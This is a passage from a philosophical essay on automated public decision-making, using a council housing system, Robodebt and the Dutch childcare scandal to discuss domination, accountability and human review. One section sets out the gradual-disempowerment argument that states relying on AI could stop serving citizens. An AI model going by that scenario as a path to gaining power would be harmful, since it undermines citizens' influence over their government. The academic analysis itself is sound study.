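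The improvement was small to moderate, and the same AI model that asked the questions also scored the discussions. Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement. Almost all the benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups with no opposing views, the discussions were poorer overall and the chatbot made no detectable difference. A panel of residents who had all taken their opinions from one adviser would probably have a discussion much like the ones in those 88 groups.

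## Political equality and domination

A resident might object to living under the power of the council's housing system even if the panel of residents argues well, the council explains the system honestly, and the system finds more families in danger than any official could. Philosophers have developed two objections to being ruled that do not depend on bad results. The first is that rule can put some people above others, and the second is that it can leave people at someone else's mercy.

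The objection to superiors appeals to relational equality, the ideal of a society where no one stands above anyone else. Elizabeth Anderson defended it in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) against philosophers who thought equality mainly meant compensating people for bad luck. Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None II* (2014), uses the ideal to explain why citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. He argues that if some people have more influence over decisions that bind everyone, the rest are to that extent their inferiors, even if the decisions are excellent. Daniel Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), uses the same ideal to explain why citizens should obey democratic decisions. Neighbours who share a road, for example, need a single decision about repairing it. If one of them ignores a fair vote and does what he thinks best,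 he makes his own judgement count for more than theirs.

The objection to being at someone's mercy is an objection to domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with one's choices and that one cannot control. Philip Pettit, a neo-republican, is the best-known theorist of domination. Domination and inequality often but not always occur together. Tenants who all depend on the whims of one landlord are equal to each other, though he dominates them all. If a town gives the members of one old family two votes each, they have a higher status than everyone else but do not dominate them, because the others can outvote the family.

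### The benevolent master

The standard example of domination is a slave whose kind master lets her work, travel and marry as she likes. Neo-republicans think she is still unfree because he decides whether to interfere with her, so freedom must require more than the absence of interference. She has good reason to watch his moods and laugh at his jokes. Greater kindness would make her life more pleasant, but he could withdraw it whenever he liked, and he would still be her superior. To be free, she needs a law that takes away his power to decide whether to interfere.

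Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that freedom needs a separate account of domination. They think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to stop her from doing various things, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere reduces it only a little. Pettit answers that a slave could then free herself by flattering her master, since flattery makes interference less likely. Carter and Kramer can reply that a slave who must flatter is not free both to travel and to be rude, so she is still less free on their view. This reply works well if the master has a temper, but less well if he would put up with any rudeness. People who still find something wrong with the relationship in that case are probably objecting to his rank.

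A housing system with a good record somewhat resembles the kind master, since families do well under it as long as its decisions favour them. But the comparison assumes that someone holds the master's position, and a machine may not be able to hold it.

### The case that automation frees people

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that people who care about domination and hierarchy should welcome automated decisions. They use "rule by automation" for any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from a red-light camera to a machine-learning model. Their main worry is the power that discretion gives officials. For example, when a council officer decides who gets a room, a mother's chance may depend on whether the officer likes her, so she may keep quiet about the damp in her hostel. An automated decision doesn't depend on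 an officer's mood or on whether she was polite.

One argument that automated systems can't dominate anyone relies on Pettit's definition, under which a dominator must be an agent, be able to interfere intentionally, and hold power that nobody controls. An automated system has no will, so on this view it doesn't meet the definition. It also applies the same rules to everyone, which leaves officials less discretion in each case. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and on this view nobody has to defer to software.

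Pettit thinks officials may have some discretion if citizens can contest their decisions, have good grounds to trust them, share equal influence over the laws, and could all accept the reasons behind those laws. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that these conditions are enough. Suppose citizens with equal influence allow the police to search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, so the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgement, and the person she searches is still subject to her choice. Pettit could say that the law can't work without such discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram reply that automation increasingly makes it avoidable.

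Sparks and Jayaram make a similar case from equality. Kolodny sees an advantage in procedures, such as a lottery, that give everybody equal influence by giving nobody any. He also writes favourably of inherited laws, because the dead have no continuing social relations with the living and so can't be their superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of machines. The motion also avoids comparing citizens' competence, which troubled Estlund.

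This is a strong argument for replacing officers' discretion with a published table of points, since no officer could then punish a family for complaining. It is a weaker argument for a system that learned its own patterns, because a family can't plan around rules that nobody can state. Sparks and Jayaram themselves say that people could anticipate such a system's decisions only if it were transparent enough, and that it should give weight only to factors everyone can accept. The system that ranked applicants by their use of capital letters would fail both conditions.

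Sparks and Jayaram also admit that their argument doesn't remove the unease they suspect anyone would feel when imagining a machine sending her to prison, even if the sentence is just. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson trace this unease to the fact that a human judge and a defendant might have been in each other's places, which isn't true of a machine. Sparks and Jayaram reply that if a society picked its lifelong rulers by lot in childhood, those rulers might have been subjects, but few people would call the result democratic.

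Sparks and Jayaram suggest that it matters that citizens can judge officials in return. A defendant can blame or resent a judge, and the judge may feel it. In a caste system, the lower castes have no standing to reproach those above them. A person can criticise a machine, but it makes little sense to resent one. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether democracy needs more than criticism. The mother can still resent the councillors who adopted the system, but they are further from her case than an officer dealing with her in person would be, and they can more easily say that they did not foresee what happened to her.

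### Rule by nobody

Replacing an official who only follows rules with a machine may change little. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, describes bureaucracies as already being algorithms, so that automating them "simply removes bureaucrats and paper". If so, Hannah Arendt's criticism of bureaucracy would apply to the automated version too. In *On Violence* (1970) she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", because it spreads decisions across so many offices that citizens can find no one responsible for them. She thought this could be the most tyrannical kind of rule, since citizens have no one left whom they could ask to answer for what the government does.

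Arendt's conclusion about the absence of a ruler is therefore the opposite of Sparks and Jayaram's. Under Pettit's definition, a system without a ruler cannot dominate, but some later republicans reject that part of the definition. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. The mugger could overpower any visitor. He will probably face punishment if he attacks a man, but the society's law and customs protect women much less. Gädeke thinks the women in this society are dominated even if no mugger ever enters the park, because society gives them lower standing.

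If she is right, domination depends on whether the rules treat some people as inferior, so, as Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge, removing the official's will from a decision does not necessarily reduce it. A housing system that ranked everyone from one estate near the bottom could treat them as inferior even if nobody involved bore them any malice. A housing system could also protect the estate's residents from officers who had always looked down on them.

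People wrote the contract for such a system, chose the training data and decided when to update the model, even if it looks to a family at the housing counter as though nobody runs it.

### The people behind the system

In his work on the "algorithmic city", Lazar argues that a person's social relation with a bot can so far be reduced to her relations with the people who design it, deploy it or steer the company behind it. He allows that generative AI may one day change this. For now, the objections about equality and domination apply to those people, even if it would make no sense to raise them against the bot.

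Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He thinks AI lets fewer people have larger effects on more choices in more lives. Before courts used risk scores, no individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The chief executive of Northpointe, which made the COMPAS risk score, could do so by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another.

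Small effects can add up to a lot of power. Suppose one contractor ranks applicants for 200 councils, each of which places 500 households a year. An adjustment that changes one placement in a hundred affects only five households in each council, which no council would be likely to notice, but it affects 1,000 across all 200. A biased housing officer could do similar harm, but only in her own town.

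Sparks and Jayaram anticipate the objection that automated systems are tools of the people who make them. They answer that laws can be tools of legislators too, and that even self-serving rules are better than decisions made case by case. People who know the rules in advance can plan and don't have to curry favour. But they agree that this is not enough, because a bank's lending algorithm may encode only the bankers' interests. A public system avoids this if representatives adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it relies on reasons that everyone could accept.

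Whether the housing motion meets these conditions depends largely on who can change the system. A law stays the same until the legislature amends it, usually in public. If the contractor can update the model between council meetings, families are subject to a power that neither they nor their representatives control. A good record doesn't remove that power, just as the master's kindness doesn't remove his. Kolodny's point about inherited laws doesn't help the contractor either, because the dead lawmakers who made those laws can no longer change them, while the contractor can still change the model.

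On Lazar's view, authorisation can restore equality between those who hold power and those who live under it. The people governed also have power over those in office, because they set limits and can replace them. Residents have that kind of power over councillors, but they have it over the contractor only if the council knows what the contractor is doing and could manage without the contractor.

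### Who supplies the systems

In several prominent cases, governments in 2026 were using AI from very large American companies. Britain's immigration judges use Microsoft's Copilot, and South Korea's president consulted Google's Gemini. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and a handful of others, including Oracle and Palantir, control leading AI research. Banks, venture capital and government agencies support them. In China, the state is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

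Control of research is different from a share of government contracts, and a council can still buy from a small local firm, though that firm may not have built its own model. According to Lazar, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make deals with the large cloud providers and sell access to their models to other businesses, which adapt them for particular uses. Two housing products with different names could therefore run on the same model and make many of the same mistakes.

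This dependence also gives suppliers a kind of power over governments. A company can suddenly disrupt a council's housing service by raising its prices, retiring a model or changing how a model behaves, while a single council can do very little to disrupt the company. Competition gives councils some control if they can switch suppliers, but much less if switching would mean retraining every officer and rebuilding records that only the old system can read.

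### Shutting the same people out

When many bodies share a supplier, a person can face the same mistake at each of them. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that people should object to this repetition more than to the arbitrariness of the algorithms itself. They call a decision rule arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. One of their examples is a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which a portable scanner stamped on images of patients who came by ambulance.

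Creel and Hellman think a single employer who uses an arbitrary hiring rule does not usually wrong the people it rejects. An employer who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces is foolish, but she has no general duty to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. She would wrong them if she rejected them for their race or broke a promise about how she would choose, but otherwise they can apply elsewhere.

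If every employer uses the same rule, a person whom it misjudges has nowhere else to apply and loses access to a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman hold that such a wide exclusion needs a justification. An arbitrary rule provides none, and even an accurate rule may not provide enough, since its accuracy may show only that the exclusion is profitable. The same people could be rejected everywhere even if the algorithm passes the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups.

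Suppose five agencies offer emergency housing, and each wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use one system, and so make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Separate systems may also make some of the same mistakes if their makers trained them on similar data. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 suitable applicants who each apply to all five agencies.

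| How the agencies' mistakes are related | Wrongly rejected at least once | Wrongly rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 41,000 | 1 |
| Half shared | about 27,500 | 5,000 |
| Identical | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle row, 5,000 people have something in their files that every system misreads, and the other mistakes are independent. Each agency makes 10,000 mistakes in every row, so its accuracy is the same throughout.

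Sharing a system reduces the number of people who are ever wrongly rejected. A family that needed approval from all five agencies, for example because each issued a different permit, would be better off with the shared system, because 90% of suitable applicants would succeed instead of 59%. But a family that needs one room needs only one acceptance, so it is far better off when the agencies' mistakes are independent. The same is true for people who need a job or a loan.

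Human officers' mistakes aren't independent either. Five officers who share a prejudice will turn away many of the same people, so a common system could shut out fewer people than they do. But few agencies can build their own tools, and many turn to the same providers. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used the same tool, HireVue, to screen job candidates. Breaking up monopolies may not solve the problem if rival companies build their tools from the same few public datasets.

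They recommend adding some randomness. Often several models are equally accurate but wrongly reject different people. In their example, one model picks nine of the ten best candidates but misses Juan, while another does equally well but misses Alice. If every employer uses the first, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the models at random for each decision, both Juan and Alice have a chance. In the housing case, suppose there are ten equally accurate models, each of which wrongly rejects a different tenth of suitable applicants. If every agency picks one at random for each application, a suitable applicant's chance of rejection by all five goes back to one in 100,000.

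Creel and Hellman's argument needs some adjustment for public bodies. An employer may owe strangers nothing, but a council has a duty to house people according to its policy, so a family may have a complaint about a single arbitrary refusal or about losing a room because of a random draw. Creel and Hellman concentrate on hiring and lending, and they accept that areas such as criminal justice carry duties of accuracy. The council could reasonably draw at random between equally good models, but it could not use the draw to excuse a bad one.

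Being excluded everywhere also harms relational equality. Rejection by one lender is bad luck, but people whom every lender, landlord and employer rejects begin to form a lower class. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) connects this exclusion with the way one disadvantage leads to another, which algorithms are likely to reinforce because they are good at detecting and exploiting existing patterns.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

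People can resist becoming a lower class by voting, but votes may not be their only hold over a government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that citizens also have leverage because states need them. The part of their argument that concerns states runs roughly as follows:

1. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states depend on their taxes, work, military service and cooperation.
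2. AI systems could take over much of this work and produce much of the revenue.
3. States would then have less reason to serve citizens, and citizens would have less power to make them do so.
4. Therefore, democratic institutions could survive in form while citizens lost most of their influence.

For the first step, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the history of the modern state. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even routine tax collection depends on most people paying without being forced. For the later steps, they compare AI-powered states to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. They also expect politicians to turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is.

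Officials are part of this leverage because they can refuse orders. Sparks and Jayaram treat an official's discretion as a power over citizens, while Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a check on rulers. Both views seem right, since the discretion that lets a housing officer punish a rude applicant also lets her refuse a cruel instruction. Replacing her judgment with an automated list removes both possibilities.

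The comparison with oil states is disputable. Andersen and Ross report that many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil wealth are less likely to become democracies. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that other lasting differences between countries could explain the pattern. They used data going back to 1800 and methods that allow for such differences, and found no tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back. Others have since challenged their result. Even if oil keeps dictators in power, that doesn't show that a country with long-established elections and courts would lose them once its revenue came from AI.

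Jedlička objects that scenarios like this leave out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality people organise, strike and vote governments out. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. A strike is also effective only while the strikers are hard to replace, so Jedlička's objection is most convincing for the early stages, when people still have the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

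*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* offers another reply, that the argument exaggerates how well institutions serve people today. Families in emergency housing pay little tax and have little work to withhold, yet many councils house them. This suggests that law and other voters' sympathy can protect people whom the state doesn't need. But those voters still have leverage, and nobody knows how well sympathy would protect people if hardly anyone had leverage.

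Some critics question whether losing influence would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett notes that the aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But aristocrats who lost their position above everyone else could live on as equals, whereas citizens who lost their influence over the state would fall below whoever controlled it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates all humans losing power to well-designed AI as about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or badly designed AI causing a catastrophe. If a few people seized power, everyone else would still be dominated, by them rather than by AI. The same piece adds that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shared human values and was wiser and less selfish than people are. Pettit would object to that arrangement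 as he does to the kind master, unless people could take the decisions back.

A proposal to tax AI faces a related problem. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing tokens, the units of text that language models process, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. Such a tax could replace lost wages and pay for housing, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, the condition Kulveit and colleagues warn about. The paper claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the free schooling and health care the Saudi state gives its citizens. Saudi Arabia illustrates a different danger, since its citizens receive these benefits from a government they cannot vote out.

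## Accountability and human review

Voters can punish a government for bad decisions, but only every few years, and only for its whole record. Suppose the housing system ranks a mother ninth, the council gives her no room, and her former partner finds her and puts her in hospital. She wants somebody to answer for that particular refusal. The officer says she followed the list. The councillors say they relied on the contractor, and the contractor says the system learned its ranking from the council's own files.

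Binns described accountability as having to justify one's conduct to someone who may impose a sanction. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens calls this person or body a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. He says the forum can also question the account and pass judgement on it.

An arrangement can have some of these parts without the others. If the contractor writes the mother a long explanation and nobody can question it, she has only been given information. A committee could question the councillors at length, but they would not be accountable to it if their answers could have no consequences for them. A council that sacks the officer nearest to the case has imposed a consequence without hearing an account from the people who chose the system. *Artificial intelligence in the exercise of public authority and the democratic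 accountability* adds that democratic accountability is broader than legal accountability and includes being able to explain what part a system played in a case. A council might persuade a judge that refusing the mother was lawful and still be unable to explain the system's part in the refusal.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

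1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns while in use can change the rules by which it acts, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control it.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible in the usual way for harm that results from what the machine has learned.
4. Society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

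Many systems that governments buy don't learn while in use and change only when their makers update them. The argument can still be adapted to them, because the makers of a large model often can't predict what it will do with a particular file either.

The usual reply is that the people who chose to deploy a machine remain answerable for it. A dog's owner who leaves the gate open is answerable when it bites the postman, even if she didn't know that it would, because she knew that dogs bite. Likewise, the councillors couldn't have known that the system would misjudge this mother, but if tests had shown that it was wrong in 100 of 1,000 past cases, they knew that it would misjudge somebody. They can explain why they accepted that error rate, whether they kept a room back for urgent appeals, and what they told officers to do about a ranking that looked wrong. They owe this explanation even if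 it shows that they did everything a careful council would have done.

Matthias could object that this makes people responsible for things they couldn't control. The objection is strong against punishing a councillor for one bad ranking, but much weaker against asking her to explain the purchase or to compensate the family. Ministers have long answered to parliament for the mistakes of officials they have never met.

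A harder problem is that the person who has to answer for a system may know nothing useful about it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for human control. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them, tracking requires that the system's behaviour respond to human reasons, and tracing requires that it lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A housing system that ranks people by their use of capital letters fails the tracking condition, and it also fails the tracing condition if the only engineer who understood the model has left the contractor.

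A council can address both failures before it signs the contract, by insisting on keeping people who understand the system and refusing to buy one that nobody understands. So the gap seems to depend less on learning than on how an institution buys and staffs its technology. Councillors can be held responsible for adopting a system that nobody will be able to answer for, but that doesn't mean they will be. Governments have escaped being held responsible for far simpler software.

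### The Robodebt sum

Robodebt, the Australian benefits scheme, contained no machine learning, and its central rule was simple division. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that the scheme was not technically an AI system.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how the scheme worked in a report whose overview appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply with an explanation the department accepted, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the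 period the employer had stated, often the whole tax year. The system did the same when people simply confirmed the employer's total, and nobody had warned them that it would.

Suppose a woman, like the fruit picker, works for only half the year. She earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights, claims benefits for the other 13, and correctly reports earning nothing in them. The system spreads her earnings over the whole year:

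A$13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight

She now appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of her claim and hidden it. Under a simplified benefit that lets people earn A$100 a fortnight and then falls by 50 cents for each further dollar, her supposed overpayment is (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights. The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to A$2,860, although she actually owes nothing.

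The averaged figures add up to her correct income for the year, which may be why the method looked harmless. But Australian law based each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight, so that people would get help when they had no money. Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never changes, but it is badly suited to casual workers and to students, whose academic year, as Austaxpolicy points out, doesn't match the tax year.

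### How every check failed

The department had matched tax records against benefit records for years before Robodebt, but only to decide which files to look at. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply details. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed more than 43 years to review them, and the government wanted the savings in its budget. So the department removed officers from most cases and left people to prove that they owed nothing.

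The duty to give an account had therefore moved from the department to people like the woman in the example. They had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Officials who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices didn't explain how the amounts were calculated.

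The department knew that many people would not reply. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% had made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded from this that 60% of the planned cases could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

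Several forums could have questioned all this, starting with the cabinet. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next March did not mention averaging and included the false claim that officials would assess income the same way as before. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, officials falsely told him that the plan had been adjusted to meet the lawyers' concerns. That April he reported that the scheme's rules accurately captured the law, and ministers quoted him in response to complaints for the next two years.

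Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, set debts aside because an average can't prove what a person earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those debts as the tribunal directed but kept averaging everyone else's income, which it could do quietly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In 2019 a woman named Masterton went to the Federal Court, and the department recalculated her debt to nil in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on the method. The government's most senior legal adviser then told the department that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and that November it had to concede in a second case, Amato's.

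Taxpayers bore most of the consequences. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The people who ran the scheme faced lighter consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six of them, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been the responsible minister in 2015. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It referred nobody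 for prosecution, because the officials' key admissions to it were inadmissible in a criminal court. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse from whose bank account the scheme took A$11,500, telling reporters that the outcome was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

Matthias's responsibility gap can't explain this. People wrote the rule and could predict exactly what it would do to a woman with six months' work, and several of them did so in writing. Accountability failed because officials withheld the account, misled or ignored the forums, and faced few consequences. But a learning system would probably have made things worse. The tribunal's members could see what was wrong with a debt because they could redo the division. If the scheme had relied on a pattern in a model's internal values, they might never have found a reason to doubt the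 debt.

Later reforms have dealt with part of the problem. Terry Carney, the legal scholar one tribunal member had relied on for criticisms of averaging, thinks the new rules protect individuals better. But in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they do little about the more powerful structural reasons why governments build such schemes.

### What the Dutch scandal adds

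Robodebt's victims could win at the tribunal, even if the department ignored the tribunal's reasoning. Dutch parents found it harder to win. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters and demanded that many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. It read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €9,000 but couldn't document €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full amount.

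Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who has the power to change it. Parents could object and appeal, but for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the authority's reading that the law left no room to reduce a disproportionate demand. Judges could therefore hear the parents' cases but believed they had no power to help. Many families who asked to see their files also received pages that officials had blacked out, so they couldn't tell what they were supposed to disprove.

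The authority had also used a machine-learning system to pick out applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the system treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. An official reviewed each application with a high risk score but did not see the reason for the score. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later. Voters were also deciding many other issues, so the result did not settle who should answer for the scandal.

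### Green's case against relying on reviewers

After Robodebt, the same lawyer summed up the Commission's main message on automation as "there should have been a human in the loop". This is a natural conclusion, since the Commission found that no one had meaningfully intervened in calculating and sending out debts in the online phase (AIhub, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). European law also relies on human oversight. But staff worked on Robodebt throughout, and a whistleblower from Centrelink, the welfare service, said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied. Adding more officers under the same instruction would have achieved very little.

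Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, makes a more general argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. Some forbid decisions without a human, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that the human's part be "meaningful". His argument can be set out in four steps:

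1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, which is to notice bad recommendations and correct them.
3. So the policies make faulty and controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing what is wrong with them.
4. They also let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability, because blame can fall on the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

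The last two steps are the most original part of the argument. Green argues that the reviewer may be worse than no safeguard, even if she catches a few mistakes, because her presence affects whether the government adopts the algorithm at all. If the council accepts the housing system only because it has a reviewer, then families who would have had their cases decided by officers instead get a system whose reviewer misses most of its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the front of a car, she absorbs the impact of a crash to protect something else. If the mother in hospital complains, the council can point to the officer who signed the list.

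Green's conclusion depends on his second step, that people cannot oversee algorithms well. If they could, the legitimacy the policies give to the algorithms would be justified.

### What experiments have found

Psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, long before governments bought AI. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its wrong instructions when other instruments, which were always right, showed something different.

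Officials in a real office might be more careful than volunteers in a simulator. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people had the same result, but it also found what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

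The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suspect the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last. The comparison is also limited, because people who follow an algorithm no more than an expert could still be following both too much.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a larger study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by an AI. The researchers asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either. The fair AI made their choices less biased by gender, but their own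 prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They worked in business, but a housing officer with a savings target might say much the same.

An algorithm's advice can also have little effect. Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a trial in a Wisconsin court. In about 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw a score estimating the defendant's risk before deciding on bail. Seeing the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a more worrying experiment, in which a score again failed to improve accuracy and in some conditions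 widened the racial disparity in people's decisions, because they anchored on the number.

### The reviewer's dilemma

Reviewers who nearly always agree with a system add little beyond a signature and the cost of their salaries. When reviewers override the system, they replace its decisions with their own. The council's test showed that this makes decisions less accurate unless more than half of the overrides are correct.

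Bail decisions suggest that most judges do not improve on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Overriding can also introduce bias. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied Kentucky, where the law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores.

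Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain where the people were better than the AI, and to lose where the AI was better. Human review therefore seems to work worst where the case for deferring to the AI is strongest, which is awkward for the professor, who grants that the housing system is the better judge of danger.

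But the dilemma can be escaped, because the other 10% of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The call screeners in Allegheny County are another exception. A technical fault sometimes caused their child-protection tool to show them miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong and they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. So Green's second step is too strong if it means that people can never do this work. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that most people can't do it under the conditions in which most governments employ them.

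### Conditions for a real check

The information a reviewer has probably makes the most difference. Angelova and colleagues' successful judges were more likely to use relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to striking events. The Allegheny screeners had the details of the call in front of them and could see that the score didn't fit. There is no particular reason to expect a reviewer who sees only what the system saw to be right when she disagrees with it. The Dutch officials were in a worse position because they knew a family's score was high but not why. The housing officer needs the system's main reasons, the original file, and ideally a conversation with the mother.

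She needs time to use them. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have many cases to review and little time. This is an observation about workplaces, and none of the experiments above tested how many minutes are enough. But it is hard to see how an officer with ten minutes for each file could read it, think about the ranking and call anyone.

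Authority is the easiest condition to check, because it should be written down. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that in a current Australian aged-care scheme, a person assesses the applicant and enters the data but can't change the program's decision. It claims that even when a claimant wins an appeal, the tribunal can only order a new assessment, and the same program decides again. It also says the country's disability agency is planning a similar system.

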